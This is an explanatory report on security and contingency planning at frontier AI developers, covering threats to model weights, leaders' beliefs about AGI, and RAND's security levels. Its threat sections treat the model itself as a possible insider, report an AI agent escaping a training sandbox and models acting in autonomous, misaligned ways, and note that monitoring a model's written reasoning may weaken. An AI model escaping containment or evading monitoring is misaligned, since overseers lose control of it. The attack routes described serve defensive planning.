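# Security and contingency planning at frontier AI developers

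## What AI developers protect, and from whom

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Security at such a company means stopping an adversary from stealing, altering or destroying what the company depends on. One security measure is to block data from leaving a server by default. Contingency planning means deciding in advance who does what if prevention fails or some foreseen event occurs. A contingency plan might state in writing who may switch that server off, and on what evidence. Developers need both because they can recover from some losses, such as the destruction of a data centre, but not from others, such as the copying of a file by an adversary.

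### Making and using a frontier model

A model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how developers build one. Engineers first gather and clean a very large amount of text, images and other data. In pretraining, the first stage of training, they run that data through the network while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections to reduce the network's mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting strengths, stored as numbers, are the model weights, and they hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without its developer.

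Post-training then makes the raw model usable. Developers train it further on good examples, reward it for answers that people prefer or that a checker can verify, as in mathematics and programming, and train it to refuse dangerous requests. Pretraining used to take most of the computing, and many descriptions of the field still assume it does. But Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026, while post-training's rose from about 5% to 55%. If that is right, a rule that restrains only pretraining now restrains much less than it did two years ago.

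The developer next combines the model with other software, such as a chat window, content filters and web search, and deploys it. Internal deployment is the developer's own use of the model, often before public release and sometimes without one. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders know very little about models at this stage. When a developer releases a model, it usually keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send queries to the model. Some developers, including most of the leading Chinese ones, publish the weights for anyone to download, and after that nobody can withdraw them.

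Distillation lets outsiders copy much of a model's ability by using it, without access to its weights. They train one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. Companies routinely do this with their own models to get cheaper versions. Bengio and colleagues report cases where as few as 1,000 examples were enough to tune a highly capable student. Because the method needs a better model to learn from, it cannot by itself put a trailing developer ahead of the leader.

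### AGI and recursive self-improvement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Companies define it differently and there is no agreed test for it, so two executives who predict AGI for the same year may be predicting different things.

Recursive self-improvement is a narrower idea, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little or no human work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says "We are not there yet", but reports that its Claude models already do some of this work. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. By September the share was 90%, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, which draws on the company's stock-market filing of October 2026.

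Choosing what to work on remains mostly a human task. Anthropic's researchers tested how well models can do it by taking 129 moments when a colleague had gone down a wrong path and asking a model for the next step. The best model's suggestion beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that the sample favors the models because it contains only moments where the person had room to do better. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that outside critics doubted self-improvement was near. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to get there.

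### The companies in December 2026

The five developers with the most computing power at the end of 2025 were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, though together they probably held under half of the world's AI computing, according to an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint reports that Anthropic took in $33 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and has signed $900.9 billion of long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing. OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. The leading developers have similarly capable models. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, first place passed from OpenAI to Google DeepMind and back within a few weeks in spring 2025. In July 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two places and the Chinese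 company Moonshot AI third, though newer models had pushed Moonshot down to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones are all in months, though they cover different sets of models and disagree about whether the gap is growing. Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. A US government centre put the best Chinese model about eight months behind in May 2026, though The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* expresses some suspicion of the centre's motives. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months in July, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave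 a figure of up to nine months in late November.

### What a thief or saboteur would gain

**Model weights.** *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the American research organisation RAND, explains that a thief can immediately run, adapt and profit from stolen weights without further research. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) adds that a thief can also remove the safety training, after which the developer has no say over who uses the model or for what. An attacker would gain little by deleting the weights if the developer keeps good backups, but one who secretly altered them could make the model serve someone other than its owner for a long time before anybody noticed. IAPS's *AI Integrity* argues that this danger gets too little attention compared with theft, and compared with outages,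 which companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent.

**Algorithmic insights** are the methods and know-how for training better models, held in code, documents and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, or roughly a threefold gain each year. Computing for the largest training runs also grew about fivefold a year. Stolen know-how also spares a thief many of the experiments needed to find out what fails. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

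Someone who steals research insights gains the capacity to build models, which may stay useful longer than any single model. The RAND researchers give the example of training on human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve it. Someone who had stolen the idea before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards. The thief still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use an insight, and some insights lose their value within a few weeks because a competitor finds the same thing. Insights are also very hard to contain, and some of the most important ones are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

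Automated research would weaken this distinction between weights and insights. If a model can do much of the work of improving models, whoever copies its weights also gains some of the capacity to produce new insights.

**Computing sites.** A data centre cannot be stolen, so an attacker gains mostly by delaying the developer's work. Thiergart argues that the incentive to cause delay rises steeply once AI does much of the research, because a developer that loses weeks at that point might never catch up. This argument is conjecture, and Thiergart concedes that nobody knows how long recovery would take. It also assumes that one attack could stop a developer, but the largest developers spread their work across many suppliers. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI on terms running into 2029, according to Hindustan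 Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Spreading the work limits the damage from any one attack, but it leaves Anthropic relying on the guards and technicians of other companies, one of which is a direct rival.

**Unreleased models.** An unreleased model is also a weight file, but stealing it gives the thief a head start as well as the model's abilities. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best freely downloadable model performed as well in computer security as closed models had six to seven months earlier. A thief who took a developer's newest internal model would skip that wait and have a hacking tool that defenders had not had a chance to prepare for. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, such models may now rival some of the best-resourced human hacking groups, while the companies' defences meet a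 standard meant to stop only criminal gangs and insiders.

**Staff.** Employees have insights in their heads and hold the passwords to the developer's other assets. Someone who recruits, bribes or frightens one of them may not need to break in. Thiergart recalls an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. Developers also have few employees for the value of what they guard. Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million over the last twelve months, according to Mint. The loss or corruption of a single senior researcher could therefore matter more than at an ordinary firm of the same value.

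### Who might try

| Threat | What they want | Why the defence differs |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Money, through ransom or resale | They look for easy targets, so thorough ordinary security sends most of them elsewhere |
| Rival companies | Know-how and model ability | They can hire staff and buy access like any customer, so the developer has to watch accounts and limit what each employee knows |
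| Insiders | Money, revenge, a cause, or nothing at all if they are merely careless | They are already past the locks, so only narrow access and monitoring help |
| States | Weights, insights, or a rival's failure | They can combine hacking, spies and pressure on suppliers, which no company can match without government help |
| Violent individuals | Injury or fear | They want no data, so protection means guards, secure buildings and private home addresses |
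| The model itself | Whatever its training has led it to pursue | It works inside the system with access that its job requires, so developers must confine it and check its actions |

Any company with valuable secrets has to guard against criminals, competitors and dishonest staff, so a developer's precautions against them don't imply a belief in AGI. But a developer prepares for a foreign government's most determined effort only if it thinks its product will be worth that effort, and it treats its own model as a possible threat only if it expects the model to act on its own.

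In practice, the categories of threat overlap. CBS News reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic warned investors about hostile states, people who take jobs under false identities, and outsiders who pressure its employees. A state's spy who gets hired as an employee is both a state threat and an insider threat, and checks designed to catch employees acting out of boredom or greed may miss such a person.

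Developers lose revenue when they stop distillation, because the people doing it are paying customers. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. According to Mint, these customers likely include other AI companies training on Claude's answers, though the figure covers every kind of violation. It amounts to around $2 billion of $33 billion, so strict enforcement could noticeably reduce revenue. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models, The Korea Times reported.

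Experts seem to agree that AI companies cannot defend against states on their own. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and research what would most improve AI security. A national strategy to deter foreign theft and sabotage ranked highest. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that several of the recommendations would help its business. However, the top-ranked item is a job for governments, so commercial interest is a less likely explanation for its ranking.

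The model itself is the newest threat on the list and the one with the least history to learn from. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, judged that systems of the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently. Ten months later, the first risk Anthropic listed for investors was that its models had already behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", and it cited recent cybersecurity incidents as an example. Thiergart proposes treating AI systems as a new kind of insider, one that may work at a larger scale and more independently than any human employee. Thiergart also thinks that no containment could indefinitely hold an AI far beyond human ability, and that strong containment can at most provide time to find something better.

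## What the leaders believe about AGI, and how belief becomes a plan

In the summer of 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was explaining a plan to new researchers and began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker". One of them interrupted to ask which bunker he meant. Sutskever answered, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," and added that going inside would be optional.

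The journalist Karen Hao reported the exchange in *Empire of AI* (2025), and Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes the passage at length from an extract in The Atlantic. Hao's source was a researcher who was in the room. Two other people told Hao that Sutskever commonly mentioned such a bunker. Their accounts support the habit rather than this particular conversation. Sutskever thought governments around the world would badly want the technology, so the core scientists working on it would need protection from people rather than from the technology itself.

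There is no public evidence that OpenAI chose a site, set aside money or built anything, and it is unclear whether anyone else in the leadership agreed with Sutskever's idea for a bunker. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, got no reply from OpenAI or Sutskever, though they asked outside working hours. Nor is it clear whether Sutskever pictured a shelter for a few bad weeks or a guarded place to go on working, which would require very different buildings. It is unusual for a company to plan a shelter for its researchers, though governments have long built them for their officials.

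One remark by one executive is weak evidence about a company, but this one has the parts of a contingency plan: an expected event (AGI arrives), a consequence (governments target the people who built it) and a measure to take beforehand. The measure will seem absurd to anyone who doubts that AGI will arrive.

### What the leaders have said

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was talking about disaster preparation years before OpenAI sold anything. In 2016 he told The New Yorker that he had guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur, on the California coast, that he could fly to (Fortune, 2023). In the same interview, he listed ways the world might end, starting with a lethal synthetic virus, then an attack by AI and nuclear war over scarce resources (SFist, 2016). His backup plan for a pandemic was to fly with the investor Peter Thiel to Thiel's house in New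 Zealand. He told Business Insider by email that most people who discuss such things see only "some tiny amount of tail risk worth planning for".

These preparations are weak evidence of beliefs about AGI, since most of the items suit a pandemic or a nuclear war and plenty of rich people who have nothing to do with AI own similar things. Altman's later answers are more relevant. At a Wall Street Journal event in 2023, according to Business Insider, he said that he had "structures" but not a bunker, and that none of it would help if AGI went wrong. On a podcast in 2025 he described the structures as basements of heavily reinforced concrete, which Ammon News' *OpenAI CEO reveals his safety plan amid ‘people dropping bombs again'* connects with fear of war. Neither Altman nor Sutskever expected concrete to stop a hostile AGI, though it may protect scientists from a government or a mob.

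OpenAI's official position in 2023 was to plan for the danger despite being unsure of it. *Planning for AGI and beyond* acknowledged that some people in the field thought the risks were fictitious, and said the company would be "delighted" if they turned out to be right but was "going to operate as if these risks are existential".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given the most detailed account of what he expects. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks it could be one or two years away, or considerably further. In a thought experiment quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he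 imagines 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He argues that a competent security official would probably call this the most serious national security threat in a century. He lists terrorists, authoritarian governments and AI companies among the groups that might misuse such power, and says it is "somewhat awkward" for him to include AI companies.

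Amodei also warns against thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". The researcher who told Hao about the bunker described Sutskever's circle in similar terms, counting him among people who believed that AGI would bring about "a rapture". So two leaders can both plan for AGI while holding quite different kinds of belief about it, one an uncertain forecast and the other something nearer to faith.

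In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which describes three possible futures. Progress might stall, which the company thinks is unlikely. AI might take over most of the work of developing AI while people still choose the direction, which is where Anthropic thinks things are probably heading. Or AI might design its successors entirely by itself. The main evidence is the length of the software tasks that models can complete. In March 2024 Anthropic's best model could complete tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later a newer model could complete tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that, twelve hours. Anthropic says that it has little idea what the third future would be like, and that small faults in today's models could compound as the models build their successors, until people lose control of them.

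OpenAI shares some of these expectations but is firmer about limits. According to The Decoder, the company believes that AI may do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028, working alongside its own researchers, but it also calls fully automating everything dangerous. On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may exceed people, and argue that even a perfectly aligned system, one that does what its makers intend, might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they don't say where the first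 limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

Many employees, not only executives, expect fast progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, the company polled 1,334 of its staff in August 2026, and the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults. In another survey a month later, the public figure was 44%. Anthropic's staff also expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while American workers expected 28%. Yet 95% of the staff thought Anthropic would have more employees within a year.

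The company ran the staff poll itself, and people who expect a lot from AI are presumably more likely to join an AI company. A Nobel-level discovery is also not the same as AGI, and expecting one does not mean fearing it. But the result makes it less likely that only a few executives hold these views, or that they merely profess them in public. It may also help explain why staff put up with inconvenient security rules, which may seem reasonable to someone who expects AI to do most of their job within four years, even if they look paranoid to an outsider.

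### Four beliefs, and what each would lead a company to do

The leaders' statements combine several beliefs that do not depend on each other. Someone can think AGI will be enormously valuable but quite safe, or dangerous but decades away. Each belief gives a company a reason to guard something different.

**AGI is a prize.** If AGI gives whoever has it a large military or economic advantage, a thief should be willing to spend up to the value of that advantage to get it. States can spend the most, so a company that believes this should build its defences against states, even if criminals attack it far more often. It should protect the model weights above all, since they contain the AGI and fit on a set of disks. It should also worry about its staff, as Sutskever did.

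Governments behave as if they want the technology. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy research group, noted reports in June 2026 that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. The same month, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Both cases involve the company's own government. This complicates a developer's planning for threats from states, because the state best able to protect it from foreign spies is also best placed to take control of its work.

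**AGI is dangerous.** On this view, the model itself is the threat, and security against outsiders doesn't protect against it. A company that believes this should confine its models during training and testing, limit what they can reach, monitor what they do, and decide in advance who can shut one down. It should also be willing to move more slowly. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman described one such measure in September 2026. OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work will be safe, before any large training run that it expects to make a model considerably more capable. Older safety policies mostly applied at release, which is too late if a model can cause harm while it is still inside the company.

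Monitoring may get harder just as it becomes more important. Developers can read the reasoning a model writes out while working on a problem, but Brockman expects this to become less useful as models do more of their computing without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. A company that took this seriously would fund new ways to monitor its models before it needed them.

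**Progress will be fast.** Faster progress makes a lead more valuable. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. On the old trend, a rival six months behind could handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader's. On the new one, it could handle tasks only about a third as long. The same six-month lead now means a wider gap in ability, so the leader has more reason to guard the research methods that produced it.

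Fast progress also limits how much is worth guarding, because rivals make the same discoveries sooner and secrets lose their value. A company that expects fast progress should therefore protect its newest methods strictly and worry less about last year's. It should also start slow projects early. If a data centre that can withstand attacks by a state takes three years to build, a company that expects AGI in two years has already started too late.

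**The transition will be disorderly.** Amodei has warned that AI could disrupt half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He adds in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the speed of progress creates an opening for "a surprise seizure of power", in which someone uses AI to get around the normal checks on government. A company that expects layoffs, public anger and political crisis should protect its people and buildings. It should also decide who takes charge if the chief executive is unreachable, and how to keep running if a supplier fails or an official serves it with an order. Most of this would be worth doing even if its models were perfectly safe and nobody wanted to steal them.

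A company that holds all four beliefs will find that they conflict. If it fears both theft and the model itself, it has reason to limit who sees the work but also to have more people check it. Fear of losing a lead discourages a pause, and Anthropic acknowledges that whoever continues while others stop could take the lead. OpenAI's answer to disorder in 2023 was to release models gradually so that society could adjust, but fear of misuse or copying is a reason to hold models back. The bunker would protect the most important scientists from some attackers, but gathering them in one place would make them a better target for others.

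These beliefs can justify spending even if they are uncertain. Suppose a measure costs *C* and removes a fraction *r* of the chance *p* of a disaster that would cost *L*. The measure is worth buying when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. With invented figures, a $100 million security programme that halves the chance of a $20 billion theft is worth buying if that chance is above 1%. If the company also counts the harm that a stolen model could do to everyone else, and puts the total at $2 trillion, the programme is worth buying if the chance is above one in ten thousand.

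So a company that thinks AGI is fairly unlikely can still justify precautions on the scale AGI would require, as long as it counts losses to others as well as its own. But this reasoning is weak because a large enough *L* justifies any action. Amodei recognizes the problem, and rejects the view that no action is too extreme when the fate of humanity is at stake, because he thinks it leads to a backlash.

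### Other explanations for the same measures

Someone who believed in AGI would do all of this, but that does not show that a company did it because of that belief. At least four other explanations are possible, all more ordinary.

The need to protect trade secrets is enough to explain OpenAI's decision in 2025 to restrict what its employees could see, without any theory about AGI. AI developers spend billions of dollars finding out how to train better models, and their staff often move to competitors. Drug companies also restrict access to their research.

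OpenAI decided in November 2026 to publish its perplexity scores over time, although it describes them as competitively sensitive. A company interested only in protecting secrets would have withheld them. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI calls it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. However, the scores may reveal less than they seem to. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that they are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains that models get from reasoning step by step.

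Warnings about AGI can serve as marketing, because a product that its maker calls dangerously powerful sounds worth paying for. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, at a value of almost $1 trillion, just as it was urging an industry-wide pause. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who found "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's essay. That seems about right to me for warnings of this kind, and a person can easily believe a warning and also use it as marketing. Hao, who has studied OpenAI more closely than most outsiders, told Scientific American in an interview published as *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* that it is really hard to tell whether Altman believes in AGI or has found the belief politically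 useful.

Leaders said some of these things in private, so marketing does not explain them. Sutskever made the bunker remark to new colleagues, and the public heard of it only two years later. Shortly before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Sutskever also told three board members that Altman was not the person who should have "the finger on the button for AGI", which was a risky thing to say about his own chief executive. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic's founders foresaw serious national security implications even earlier, when a model cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, though this is his own recollection, and a flattering one.

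Legal duties can explain some of what AI developers do and say about risk. Amodei lists laws in California, New York and Illinois that Anthropic supported, and describes their purpose as transparency. Such laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. The European Union's AI Act also requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models. If a developer introduces a measure just before one of these rules takes effect, it is probably doing so to comply. Securities law requires a company that sells shares to tell investors about serious risks, so the alarming passages in Anthropic's stock-market filing are weaker evidence of belief than the same words in a voluntary essay.

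Law and belief are hard to separate at Anthropic because the company helped to pass some of the rules it now obeys. Amodei wants more, including a duty to protect model weights. If Congress imposed that duty, the law would require Anthropic to protect its weights, partly because of what its own leaders believe.

**Reaction to incidents.** OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026. Constantin links the pause to an AI agent that had escaped from a training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. Brockman told an interviewer that OpenAI also stopped work on a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security after a security incident involving one of its models and the AI platform Hugging Face. A company with no opinion on AGI might well have reacted the same way to a serious breach. Anthropic, by contrast,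 said that no incident prompted its six-week delay to training.

Leaders' beliefs also affect how they interpret incidents. Someone who thinks of a model as a tool sees its escape as a software bug, while someone who expects its successors to be far more capable sees the same escape as a warning. The company acted when it did because of the incident, but how much it was willing to spend may have depended on its leaders' beliefs.

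### What would tell the explanations apart

The explanations predict different timing and different costs.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in AGI | Measures come before any law or incident, tighten as models improve, and cost more than the company's own losses would justify | The company drops them when money is short or a rival catches up |
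| Trade secrets | Measures cover whatever gives a commercial edge, with rival companies as the main worry | The company gives away valuable findings, or spends heavily on threats that no rival poses |
| Marketing | Measures are visible, cheap, and close to a product launch or a sale of shares | The company pays for expensive measures and keeps quiet about them |
| Legal duty | Measures match the wording and start date of a rule, and look alike at every company it covers | The company started years earlier or goes well beyond the rule |
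| Reaction to incidents | Measures follow an event within weeks and fix the weakness it exposed | The company prepares for things that have never happened |

By these tests, the bunker remark is good evidence of what Sutskever believed, because he made it in private and no law or known incident prompted it. It is poor evidence of what OpenAI did, because talking about a bunker commits the company to nothing. OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", which makes it more than talk, but the pause followed an incident, so it cannot show that the company would have acted on belief alone. A measure that required a real sacrifice, was unannounced and did not respond to anything would be much stronger evidence. Outsiders are unlikely to see one, since the company's silence about it is part of what would make it convincing. Dated budgets and board minutes would help most,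 but those usually become public only through lawsuits or leaks.

AI companies' continued model releases are weak evidence that their leaders doubt their own warnings. Leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Executives who think AGI is a prize that a less careful rival will otherwise win would keep releasing models, as would executives who only want revenue. Continued releases are also consistent with Altman's stated position, since he wrote in September that "pacing" does not mean stopping and that progress would continue to be rapid.

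### The sceptics' case

Some of the most prominent sceptics are strong supporters of AI. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at a technology conference in Paris in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. He said Amodei thinks AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Huang wanted AI developed in the open, because nobody should have to trust a company that works in secret and then announces that the result is safe. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win regulations that would hurt smaller companies. In August, Sacks had argued that AI was not improving itself explosively, as some had predicted. If it were, he said, one company should have left the rest behind, but the leading models performed similarly.

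There is a serious argument that fear of AGI gives a large company an excuse for secrecy, a reason to keep its weights closed, and a case for rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The company would benefit commercially from all three even if AGI never came, as long as the danger was believable. Outsiders have trouble checking whether the danger is real, because the secrecy it is supposed to justify hides most of the evidence.

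Other critics add that the goal is vague. Hao calls AGI a "faith-based idea" and argues that there is no scientific consensus on what intelligence is, let alone on when a machine has matched it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI has grand 'plans' for AGI* reported criticism of the AGI plan that OpenAI published in 2023. The linguist Emily Bender objected to a company deciding for itself what "benefits all of humanity", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus saw "delusions of grandeur". A contingency plan that starts when AGI arrives is of little use if nobody can tell when it has arrived.

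Huang and Sacks have interests too. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies build AI and nobody slows down, and Sacks is a technology investor. These interests don't make them wrong, just as Anthropic's interests don't make Amodei wrong.

Amodei denies ever having held the view that Huang attributes to him. He has also pointed out that Anthropic supported exempting companies with revenue under $500 million from California's law, which suggests that he isn't trying to use regulation to crush start-ups. The leaders have partly addressed the objection about secrecy. In the September statement that The Free Press Journal reported, Altman argued that the public deserves assurance that AI companies will act responsibly, and he welcomed the idea of independent auditors. Auditors can see information that the public can't, but only as much as the company or the law allows.

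Sacks's observation about the runaway still holds, since the leading models remain close to each other. But it is evidence against one company pulling far ahead, not against fast progress, because a whole group can speed up together. Anthropic reports that its models' success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Its data also offer sceptics a better argument than Sacks's. Anthropic's best model usually beat the human in a test of research judgement, but the test used only moments where the human had gone wrong. When researchers repeated it on 127 moments where the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic replies that most progress in AI comes from patient trial and error, which models already do well, and that judgement may be another skill that models lack for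 a while and then acquire.

The leaders' best reply to sceptics holds even if AGI never arrives. Within weeks of starting to check important software around the world with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious security flaws. A criminal with a stolen copy could look for the same flaws to exploit them. That is reason enough to guard the weights closely, even for someone who agrees with Huang about everything else. It is not a reason to build a bunker or to plan for the day when a company hands over control of its work. A sceptic can still fairly ask what, apart from belief in AGI, could justify the cost of measures like those.

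## Security levels, and where the companies stand

Developers, their critics and the press mostly describe AI security using a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind an operation, and matches a security level to each class. A developer at security level 3 (SL3), for example, can probably stop attackers of the third class and below. The scale covers only the theft of model weights, not sabotage, and RAND later built a separate scale for algorithmic insights.

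### Five attackers, five levels

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try one trick on everybody | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Reputable cloud services, multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opening | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | The same basics applied everywhere, weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
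| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Few people with access to the weights, restricted ways of using them, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Limits built into hardware, encryption of weights while in use, vetting of investors, four layers |
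| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection for key staff, eight layers |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL1 and SL2 are mostly basic security practices that any software company ought to manage. At SL3, the developer has to assume that an attacker may already be inside, either as an employee or as someone using an employee's laptop. At SL4, the developer stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the points that matter most. At SL5, it puts security ahead of keeping the service running.

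RAND's definitions become more cautious at higher security levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" the attackers it is meant to stop, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. A developer at SL5 should therefore still expect a few of the most determined operations to succeed.

RAND lists 38 ways an attacker could get the weights, in nine groups. An attacker can run code on the developer's machines, use stolen passwords, break the system that checks passwords, or avoid that system by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. They can attack the AI software itself or rebuild the model from its answers. They can listen in on networks, including some with no internet connection, or enter the building, in the extreme case with soldiers. They can also tamper with something the developer buys, or bribe, blackmail or plant an employee.

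Most of these attack routes have already been used against someone. RAND included a route only if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the route was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. A USB cable that gives an attacker full control of a device costs $180. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, even though a fix had been available for more than two years. Strength against one group of routes does not make up for weakness against another, so a developer can spend heavily on securing its network and still lose the weights to a bribed technician.

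The levels rest on expert opinion rather than trials. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. RAND suspects that, if anything, it has underestimated attackers, because most state operations never become public.

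### How SL3 stops a gang but not a state

Suppose a gang of ten skilled hackers has $1 million and several months to steal the weights of a new model. It tricks a researcher into opening a web page, and a flaw in the browser lets it take over the laptop. In RAND's illustration, such a flaw might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, which is half the gang's budget. At an SL3 developer, the laptop contains no weights. The researcher can use the model only through software designed to make copying hard, and more direct access needs a colleague's approval. The gang now needs either a corrupt employee or another rare flaw, this time in a small, closely reviewed program. The developer also monitors for unusual behaviour and plants decoy files that raise an alarm when someone accesses them. These obstacles will probably lead a gang that wants money to choose another target.

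A leading intelligence service can attempt the same theft with much less effort. It already has a stock of flaws that software makers don't know about, and it can reuse them. It can use one on the laptop and another on the program that guards the weights. If that fails, it can send a spy to apply for a job, or tamper with equipment before delivery. RAND found eight routes that are probably out of reach for gangs but open to states, and a developer aiming for SL3 has no particular reason to defend against those. The service can also wait, and most intruders of this class stay hidden for years.

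A rough calculation with invented figures shows why RAND doubles the layers of defence at each step above SL3. If a criminal gang gets past any one layer one time in ten, two layers reduce its chance of getting through to 1%. If a state gets past any one layer seven times in ten, its chance is 49% with two layers, 24% with four, and about 6% with eight.

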